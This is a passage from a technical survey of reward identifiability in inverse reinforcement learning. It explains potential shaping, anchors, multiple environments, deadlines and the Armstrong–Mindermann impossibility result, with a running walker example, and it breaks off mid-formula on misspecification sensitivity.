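If a person chooses by softmax, their behaviour usually rules out the zero reward. A softmax chooser who cared about nothing would take each of two routes on half the mornings, so a walker who goes through the park on 80% of them must care about something. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain that researchers repeat the constant-reward example so often that the problem looks hopeless, when whether the reward can be identified depends on the human model and the environment.

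The reward's additive constant and scale are harder to determine. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so it doesn't change the agent's choices. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the choices of a perfectly rational agent either. For a softmax agent, it has the same effect as multiplying β by that number, so a learner can recover the scale only if it already knows β, which Cao and colleagues assume it does.

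Neither gap matters much for planning, because a policy that is best for r is also best for 3r + 7. But the constant matters if the person can end the task early, since it adds up over a longer task, and the scale matters if the learner has to weigh one person's reward against another's.

### Potential shaping

A further change to the reward does far more damage. Pick any function h that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

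$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s).$$

The person gets an advance on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. To see why behaviour cannot reveal h, suppose that every state's value falls by its potential, so that $V_h = V - h$. Then

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[h(s')] - h(s) + \gamma E[V(s') - h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s).$$

The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, h(s), so the best action is still the best, and the factor exp(−βh(s)) cancels in the softmax formula. Taking the maximum of these values, or the softmax version of it, gives V(s) − h(s), as assumed.

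A small example without discounting shows the harm. A person in a hall can leave the building by the left door, which is worth 1 to them, or by the right door, which is worth 0 and leads out through a room. The room has a potential of 5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, straight out | 1 | 1 |
| Right door, into the room | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
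| Out of the room | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

Going left earns a total of 1 and going right earns a total of 0, whichever column is correct. If builders remove the room, the right door leads straight outside. A learner that has inferred the shaped reward still assigns 5 to the right door, but the penalty for leaving the room, which used to cancel that 5, no longer applies. The learner chooses the right door, expecting 5, and the person gets 0 instead of 1.

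The error depends on how the learner stores its reward. If it had attached the 5 points to arriving in the room, they would have disappeared along with the room. Cao and colleagues describe a similar 1999 result by Ng and others, which shows that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment when the reward also depends on the next state. That doesn't solve the problem here, because the learner has never seen the right door lead outside and its recordings contain no information about what that step is worth.

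For a softmax chooser, potential shaping is the only ambiguity once β is known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002: two rewards produce the same choices in a given environment exactly when they differ by a shaping term. Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula. For any function v at all, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

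$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, E[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

The recordings fix the logarithm and leave v completely free. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

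The walk to work has two states and two actions, and hence four rewards. The walker's choices show that the park is 5 points better than the road when the bridge is open and 5 points worse when it is shut, but not how a morning with the bridge open compares with a morning when it is shut. If both routes were worth 30 points more whenever the bridge is shut, the walker would seem to love the repairs but would make the same choices. The choices would therefore give a learner no evidence about whether to petition the city for quicker repairs.

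The reward models used in RLHF are underdetermined in a similar way. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the formula's predictions. This is harmless while users choose the prompts, but the comparisons give no basis for ranking an answer to one prompt above an answer to a different prompt.

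### When the ambiguity matters

In the environment where the demonstrations took place, every reward that differs from the true one by a shaping term leads to the same best policy, so a planner can use any of them. This remains true under some hypothetical changes to the environment. If the city charges the walker a toll of 3 points for the park path, the learner can subtract 3 from that route under every candidate reward, and all the candidates will still give the same best route. They will also do so if the road closes. In both cases the remaining actions lead to the same places as before, so the algebra above still holds.

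The candidate rewards can lead to different behaviour when the effects of actions or the discount factor change, because the term γE[h(s′)] was correct only for the old environment. Cao and colleagues connect this with Robert Lucas's 1976 warning to economists that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy, so a forecaster who has only fitted the old rules will make wrong predictions.

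The 2018 experiment with the disabled robot, described in the first section, was an early test of this kind, because the injury changed what each motor command did. A reward with the wrong potential built into it could have sent the robot anywhere. The reward that Fu and colleagues had inferred still worked because of a restriction they had placed on it.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

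Fu and colleagues split their discriminator's score f into a reward g and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

h is meant to absorb the potential and leave the reward in g. If g could depend on the action as well as the state, the split between g and h would be arbitrary. When each action has only one possible outcome, a designer could pick any h, set g(s, a) to log π(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s), and get a perfect fit. Fu and colleagues therefore allowed g to depend only on the state, which assumes that people care about where they are and not about what they do there.

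Kang works out what else has to hold before g equals the true reward plus a constant:

- The true reward must itself depend only on the state.
- Every action must have a single certain outcome.
- Training must reach the point where the discriminator cannot separate the person from the policy at all.
- The states must be linked. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same place, and chains of such links must join all the states together.

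If any of these conditions fails, so does the guarantee. An ordinary routine can violate the last one. Suppose a person spends each night at one of several addresses and each day at one of several others. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every night state and subtracting 10 from the reward of every day state leaves the person's choices unchanged, because each pair starting from a night contributes 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But the learner now concludes that the person hates their days. A single address where they sometimes stay for two consecutive periods could break the pattern.

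Cao and colleagues prove a version that allows for chance. It assumes softmax choice and requires each state to have as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. Kim and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme, an environment that moves the person to a random state whatever they do. Even if one state were worth 10 points more than the others, the person would choose at random, just as they would if all states were worth the same, so their choices give no evidence about which state they prefer.

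Behaviour can at least rule out a state-only reward, because most policies are incompatible with one. For example, the walker's route has no effect on the bridge, so a reward that depended only on whether the bridge was open would give them no reason to prefer either route. To explain their preference with a state-only reward, the designer would have to treat each stretch of path as a separate state.

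The robot experiment came fairly close to these conditions. In a typical physics simulator, the same push from the same position always has the same effect, and progress depends largely on position and speed. But no trained network reaches the exact endpoint that the theorem requires. The crawl is therefore good evidence that the inferred reward was accurate enough for that injury, but weaker evidence that the method had found the true reward.

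### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity differently, by assuming that they already know the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given.

Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, in Kang's presentation, assumes a softmax chooser and a researcher who knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Set β to 1 and the anchor's reward to 0, and write $a_s$ for the anchor in state s. Ratios of choice probabilities give the difference between any action and the anchor:

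$$\log\pi(a \mid s) - \log\pi(a_s \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_s)$$

The anchor's known reward then yields an equation for the values alone:

$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\, E[V(s') \mid s, a_s]$$

This has exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. Once the learner has V, it can compute Q for every action, and then the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

For the walker, the road could serve as the anchor. If the learner knows that the road is worth −20 whether or not the bridge is open, it can infer from the two gaps of 5 points that the park is worth −15 when the bridge is open and −25 when it is closed. It can then work out that an open bridge is worth 5 points a morning to someone who always takes the better route.

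Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences among actions the model can represent. That is right for fitting the model, but not for every forecast. Suppose the road is crowded when the bridge is shut, so its true reward is then −24. An open bridge would be worth 9 points a morning, but the learner would still estimate 5. The walker's choices couldn't reveal the mistake, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from asking the walker.

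### Watching the person somewhere else

A second environment can provide information about the reward that the first one lacks. Suppose the builders have removed the room, as before, but this time the person chooses in the hall while the learner watches. A softmax chooser with β = 1 and the true reward still goes left 73% of the time, but with the shaped reward they would go left less than 2% of the time. The learner can reject the potential of 5 after a few visits, and with enough visits it could work out the room's potential from the exact proportion.

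Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem about softmax choosers. The learner must know β, along with the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments, and the person must have the same reward in both. If two rewards fit all the behaviour, their difference has to be a shaping term in each environment, with some potential w in one and $\tilde w$ in the other:

$$w(s) - \gamma E[w(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\, \tilde E[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

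If every solution makes at least one of the potentials constant, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states in plain terms that watching both environments will not identify the reward if some pair of potentials produces the same shaped reward in both.

There are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so two environments are typically enough, provided that the person's actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Watching the walker in a second city that shuts its bridge twice as often would still not show the learner how the walker feels about the repairs, because the walker's route would still have no influence on the bridge. The learner would learn more from a city where foot traffic wears the bridge out, because a walker who minded the repairs would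 sometimes take the road to reduce the wear.

Two environments can also satisfy the theorem but be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may then be close to having other solutions, in which case small errors in estimating the policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

People who choose perfectly reveal less about their reward, because their choices never show how strongly they prefer anything. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) compensates by letting the learner choose the transition probabilities and watch the person under each choice. According to Cao and colleagues, observing the person in suitably chosen environments then determines a state-only reward up to a constant and a positive scale. The method is a binary search, which can be pictured as offering the person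 a choice between one state for certain and a gamble between two others, and adjusting the odds until they switch.

Few experimenters can change the environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner with only a limited set of environments to choose from. Because observing people takes time and effort, the learner should choose the environments that narrow the set of possible rewards fastest.

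Confusing two candidate rewards does no harm in a new environment if both would lead a softmax chooser to the same choices there. If the choices would differ, the learner could tell the rewards apart by watching the person in that environment, provided that the person acts before the learner does and that the move has not changed what the person wants.

### Using a deadline

Kim and colleagues show that one environment can be enough if the task has a deadline. In the hall, if time runs out after a single step, a person with the shaped reward would take the right door and collect 5 without losing it later. A person with the true reward would still tend to go left. In a task without an end, every such gain is eventually cancelled, so this evidence never appears.

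Their theorem covers softmax choosers in deterministic environments where every journey starts from the same state. With β = 1, the probability of a whole journey is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so if someone takes one journey e times as often as another, it must be worth 1 point more to them. The states and actions in each journey are known, so the totals form a system of linear equations for the individual rewards.

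The shape of the environment determines whether those equations have a single solution. When the person can get from any state and action to any other and the deadline is long enough, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor greater than 1. A place where the person can stand still is enough, because it provides a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design the maze so that the mouse can stay put. They also provide a fast way to test an environment for this property before collecting data.

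Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with random outcomes, again if the actions are varied enough, and also to tasks with a known reward at the end. All these results assume that the person knows when the task ends and plans for it exactly. That assumption may suit a timed game, but a mouse is unlikely to meet it.

### Preferring the simplest reward

A deadline no longer helps determine the person's reward if that reward may change from one step to the next, because every step then has its own unknown potential. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this case by preferring simple explanations. They assume softmax choice, a finite deadline and known transition probabilities, and propose two notions of simplicity.

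One condition is sparsity, which requires the reward to change as seldom as possible. An algorithm by Shehab and colleagues works backwards from the deadline, extending one constant reward over as many steps as that reward can explain. When the fit fails, the algorithm records a change and starts again with a new reward. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time.

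The other idea is that a few features should account for the reward at every step, though the learner doesn't know beforehand which ones. Mathematically, this means looking for a reward table with the lowest possible rank. This is hard in general, so the method solves an approximation instead.

In several small grid worlds, the resulting rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods. But the theorem only guarantees a reward with the fewest changes, which may not be the true one. If a walker tires of the park in three stages, but two stages would explain the same choices, the algorithm will return two.

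### Acting on the average of the rewards that fit

A learner often has to act somewhere new without an anchor, a second environment or a deadline. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Many existing methods in effect pick one reward from this set, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Minimising the worst possible regret over the set is more cautious, but can be overly conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average regret, which, as in the first section, means planning with the average reward.

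The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so averaging over it requires limits. The usual choice, which goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen anything. They limit the values and advantages instead of the rewards, and prove that every policy of the relevant kind then gets the same weight.

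The averages turn out to be very simple. For a softmax chooser, take Cao and colleagues' formula and average over all the value functions v within the limits. Positive and negative values balance, the terms in v vanish, and up to scale what remains is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the person always chooses perfectly, the average reward in every state they visited is 1 for the action they took and 0 for the others. The learner can estimate either version from recordings alone, without a map.

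In the hall, this reward gives the left door 1 and the right door 0. After the builders remove the room, the learner still correctly chooses the left door, whereas a learner that had picked the shaped reward would choose wrongly. But suppose the person had only ever gone left to reach the café, and the builders swap what lies behind the two doors. The learner will still go left, because its reward is attached to the door rather than the café.

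Lazzati and Metelli ran similar simulations on a ten-by-ten grid. The person moved with arrow actions, and in the new environment each arrow moved the learner in the opposite direction. The learner mostly tried to repeat the person's actions in the squares where the person had taken them. Its behaviour closely resembled that of a policy designed to copy how often the person took each action in each square.

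That choice is defensible when a learner has no other information, but it gives up much of what made a reward more useful than imitation. If the walker's month of recordings contains only mornings with the bridge open, the perfect-chooser version assigns half a point to each route when the bridge is shut, so it gives no guidance on the first morning of repairs. The learner in the first section, which settled on 25 for the scenery, favoured the wrong route that morning. It favoured a route at all only because its designer had assumed that the scenery is worth the same whether the bridge is open or shut.

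## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

So far, the learner's model of the human has been exactly right. Suppose instead that the walker wants to get there quickly but wrongly believes the road is closed. They go through the park every morning, just as someone who loves the scenery would.

We can add a mistaken belief to the earlier calculation with two candidate rewards, keeping the rewards and β the same. The learner starts with a probability of 0.45 for "wants scenery", 0.45 for "wants speed", and 0.10 for "wants speed but thinks the road is closed". It assigns a walker with the false belief the same probability of choosing the park as one who wants scenery.

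| Park walks | "Wants scenery", false belief omitted | "Wants scenery", false belief included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 81.8% |

If the model includes the false belief, the probability it assigns to "wants scenery" can't rise above 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, however many walks are recorded. Each walk makes it less likely that the walker wants speed and knows the road is open, but the odds between a taste for scenery and the false belief stay at the 4.5 to 1 set by the designer's priors. If the model omits the false belief, the probability of "wants scenery" is close to 1 after ten walks, and nothing in the recordings shows that an explanation is missing.

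The learner can separate the cases by telling the walker that the road is open. If the walker believes this and still goes through the park on the next three mornings, the probability that they want scenery rises to 98.9%. If they take the road on the next two mornings, it falls to 38%.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The closed road is one instance of a general difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put in mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the process by which the person gets from their reward to their behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits, biases and false beliefs. Applying it to the reward gives the policy:

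$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner observes only the human's policy, π, and has to split it into a planner and a reward. To set other difficulties aside, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has complete information about π and how the environment works.

Any reward R fits a person's recorded behavior if it is paired with the right planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces the person's policy π. Then p(R) = π whatever R is, and the pair matches every recording. For example, someone recorded walking among trees may love scenery and plan well, or may hate trees and plan very badly.

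In the previous section, we could often tell two rewards apart by watching the person in a second environment. That doesn't help here, because a sufficiently strange planner can map any reward to the person's behavior in both environments.

A learner in this position could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy ρ the learner follows, some reward that it cannot rule out gives ρ at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward:

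$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\rho',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho',R)$$

The factor of one half arises because, for every reward R, the learner must also consider −R. Suppose the best and worst policies under R differ in value by M. A policy that falls x short of the best under R falls M − x short of the best under −R. These shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them must be M/2 or more. For a single choice between two routes, with rewards between −1 and 1, M is 2. A learner that commits to either route may fall 2 short of the best, while one that tosses a coin falls at most 1 short on average.

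That is a worst case. A learner can expect to do much better if it has good reasons to think some rewards are more likely than others, but it needs a source for those reasons.

### Why simple explanations are not enough

Scientists face a similar problem whenever infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, often called Occam's razor, does not rescue the learner. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three pairs that nobody would accept as accounts of a person turn out to be among the simplest:

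| Planner | Reward | The walker on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and walks by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they hate most |

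The proof compares program lengths. A short program can build each of these pairs from π, so none of them is much more complex than π. In the other direction, anyone who has a pair (p, R) that fits can obtain π by running the planner on the reward, so π is not much more complex than any such pair. Putting the two together,

$$K(\text{pair in the table}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

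where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the short programs. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the ones in the table, and that includes the true one. The proof requires a programming language in which these operations really are short. Some such condition is unavoidable, since anyone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program.

A fourth pair is more dangerous. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do. Then

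$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

For any correct pair of planner and reward, another pair fits the person's behavior equally well but has the opposite reward, and it is longer only by two changes of sign. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program, so it gives the two pairs nearly equal weight. A machine that acted on the negated reward would pursue whatever the person likes least.

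Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims about the three simple pairs and the negated one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that any reasonable account of a person is more complex than the pairs in the table. "Reasonable" means compatible with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has formalised.

They give three arguments for the conjecture. First, human biases are detailed. In one experiment, people who thought about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to reproduce such differences. Second, judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long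 looked for a simple way to infer people's aims from their behaviour without finding one.

A simplicity prior favours the wrong explanations over the reasonable pair if the conjecture is true and ranks them equally if it is false, so the learner cannot pick out the reasonable pair in either case. The result about the negated pair does not depend on the conjecture.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that if a program's running time counts toward its complexity, the pair with zero reward is still among the simplest, and so are the other two if the planner can read the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixture that uses different pairs in different situations could meet that requirement.

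### What the argument leaves out

In the theorem, the learner has only a complete record of behaviour and a preference for simplicity. A real learner might have other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell the two cases apart, provided they knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

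Asking Alice what she wants does not, on its own, settle what her reward is. Her answer is also behaviour, so it is already part of π, and for any reward there is some planner that would produce it. To learn from her answer, the learner must assume that people who say they want money usually do. It needs similar assumptions to learn from the comparisons, corrections and approvals described earlier. Telling the walker about the road worked because the learner assumed that an informed walker tends to take the route they prefer.

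People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way of pursuing them, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

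Softmax choice is a normative assumption of this kind, since it assumes that people more often do what is better for them. The theorem is therefore compatible with the successes of inverse reinforcement learning, but it implies that they depend partly on a premise that further recordings cannot test. Appealing to shared human judgement also has limits, because the cultural differences that support the conjecture suggest that people share only some of their judgements.

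### Building in known biases

The most direct way to supply normative assumptions is to write down mistakes that psychologists have documented. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value.

With k = 1 and delays measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

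Evans and colleagues model both people who foresee such reversals and people who don't. On the way to a vegetarian café, someone who doesn't foresee them takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in, while someone who does takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, their beliefs, how much they discount the future and how random their choices are, all at once.

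In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, having taken the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is close to an even split.

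In another test, similar to the walker's case, a person takes the long route to the café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. They may have taken that route to avoid being tempted by doughnuts, or because they wanted noodles and mistakenly thought the shop was open. Both the model and the human judges rated the second explanation as more likely.

These experiments measure agreement with human intuition, because there was no real diner whose preferences anyone could check. This standard is sensible for capturing assumptions that people share, but it cannot reveal mistakes they share. Evans and colleagues listed finding alternatives as a priority.

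A known bias can make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives an example in which a person must risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so a learner can't infer the preference from their movements. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer which one they want.

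Uncertainty can help for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), by Laidlaw and Russell, analyses yes-or-no decisions made without full information, where a person's preferences are how they weigh two kinds of mistake against each other. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella reveals little if the forecast is always certain. If they start carrying it when the chance of rain reaches 20%, getting wet must be about four times as bad for them as carrying it for nothing. Laidlaw and Russell show that more uncertain decisions make this trade-off easier to identify, and can reveal it exactly even when the person decides imperfectly.

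### Learning the planner from data

No list of biases is likely to be complete, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to train a neural network to imitate the person's planner. Because of the impossibility result, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, then tried two ways of determining the person's planner.

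One way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make is to start with tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. A neural network learns from these tasks how the person gets from reward to behaviour, and the learner then uses the network to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks from the person's behaviour. The other way is to assume that the person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's actual behaviour.

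Shah and colleagues tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated people in small grid mazes. These included people who were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, each with and without softmax noise. For each method, they planned with the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward the plan collected.

| Human model | Average share of the best possible reward |
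|---|---|
| Assume that people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is a practical counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the assumption that people are nearly rational, the learner found almost nothing useful about what they wanted. Yet for all twelve kinds of person, it predicted their actions in new mazes better than the version that started from a perfect planner. For perfectly rational people, its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 63.6% for the other version. Anyone choosing between the two methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one that learned an almost useless reward.

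Learning the planner also loses some reward, because the network only approximates planning. When the person chose perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. But the exact planner did badly when its assumptions were wrong. It recovered only 8.7% when the person was rational apart from softmax noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between flexible networks and built-in knowledge of human biases.

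Their best method used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to interpret another 1,000. The experimenter can look up those rewards in a simulation, but with real people, somebody has to judge what the person wanted in each of the first 7,000 tasks, and that judgement requires its own normative assumptions.

### Imperfect and inexperienced people

A builder may know roughly how good people are at a task without knowing how they go wrong. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this information in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each person, the builder specifies an upper limit ε on how much true reward that person loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every person stays within their limit.

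Suppose the walker loses at most 5 points a morning. They take the park path when the bridge is open, so −30 + w must be at least −25, and the scenery is worth at least 5. A friend with the same tastes always takes the road and loses at most 8 points. The park path can therefore be worth no more than −12, so the scenery is worth at most 18. This narrows the range from 0–40 to 5–18. When the bridge is shut, the detour is better only if the scenery is worth more than 20, so the learner can rule it out. The learner can do this without assuming that the walker chooses perfectly or knowing why either person makes mistakes.

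Adding people can only shrink the set of rewards not yet ruled out. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, when the demonstrators are varied enough, this set can converge on rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a ranking-based method keep a fixed error, however well the data suit each method. Experiments in grid worlds and with language models agreed with the theory.

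The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. If the builder says that the friend loses at most 2 points, the range becomes 5–12, which excludes the true value of 15. The midpoint is 8.5, so a learner that plans with it sends the walker down the road on mornings when the park would be better. The two walkers' choices are consistent with the false limit, so the learner can't detect the error from them.

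Other people make mistakes because they are still discovering what they like, as in the earlier example of someone new to a city. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a machine can infer by watching such a person. In one of their models, they assume only that the person's average loss per step eventually shrinks to zero. The machine can then learn what is best for the person by assuming that they prefer whatever they did last. When there is only one situation to choose in, the machine's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

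The machine cannot learn how strongly the person prefers that option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, there is some person of this kind for whom the error in the method's reward estimates never fades. After a few months, the newcomer's habits would show that the park path is their favorite, but not whether the scenery is worth 11 or 35 to them. The machine needs that value when the bridge shuts.

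If the person's choices instead settle into a softmax pattern with known β, their frequencies reveal how strongly the person prefers each option, given a fixed normalisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for both one-off and sequential choices. Whether a method can also match the person's choice probabilities efficiently is still conjecture.

### What a slightly wrong human model costs

Even a carefully built model of human behavior will be somewhat wrong. How much this matters depends on the kind of error and on how the learner will use the reward.

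Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the inferred reward has exactly the same best policies as the true one despite misspecification, meaning any difference between the learner's human model and the way people really behave. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no such guarantee under any misspecification. A learner that assumes softmax choice still gets the best policies right as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if the exact frequencies are quite unlike softmax.

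The walker who thinks the road is closed fails this test because their most frequent action is not their best one. Random slips are therefore much less harmful than a systematic mistake that changes what the person usually does.

Skalse and Abate also find that a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, but this holds only if the learner can rescale every part of the reward. Suppose the walker's β is 0.2 and they prefer the park by 5 points, so they take it on 73% of mornings. A learner that assumes β is 0.05 needs a 20-point preference to explain the same choices. If it has already fixed the penalty per minute at 1 point, it must value the scenery at 30 points instead of 15. Both values favour the park while the bridge is open, but only 30 favours the detour when the bridge is shut. If the learner could also raise the penalty per minute, the error would cancel out.

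None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under this strict standard. Skalse and Abate suggested in 2022 that a small error might still leave the inferred reward's best policies similar to the true ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they tested that idea with a measure of distance between rewards, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and can be as large as 1. They found that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, where the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

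When large gains and losses almost cancel, a small error in the assumed discount factor can change which choice looks better. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.91 can gain 1,000 now and lose 1,090 one step later. The loss counts for 991.9 today, so accepting is worth 8.1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and matches the strength of this preference will infer a loss of about 1,102. At the person's real discount factor, that loss counts for about 1,003, so refusing looks better.

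Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse an inference. A softmax chooser with β = 1 who prefers the park by 0.01 points takes the park on 50.25% of mornings, while one who prefers the road by 0.01 points takes the park on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point can make one preference look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, including softmax, can guarantee any bound below 1 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards under such errors.

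This example also shows why the theorem can sound worse than it is. Mistaking one of these walkers for the other loses 0.01 points a morning, but the measure counts this as the largest possible error because it doesn't account for the scale of the rewards. Holding the overall size of the reward constant would not remove the problem, since most of that size could come from a shaping term that has no effect on choices. In a new environment, where the shaping term may matter, the loss could be much larger.

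Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a worst case. When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, they can construct for any set of recordings a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The construction makes the person far more likely to take the recorded actions, within bands so narrow that their total probability hardly changes. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases tailored to a particular data set.

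Under stronger conditions, they prove that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model:

$$E\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person's policy} \,\Vert\, \text{model's policy}) \big]$$

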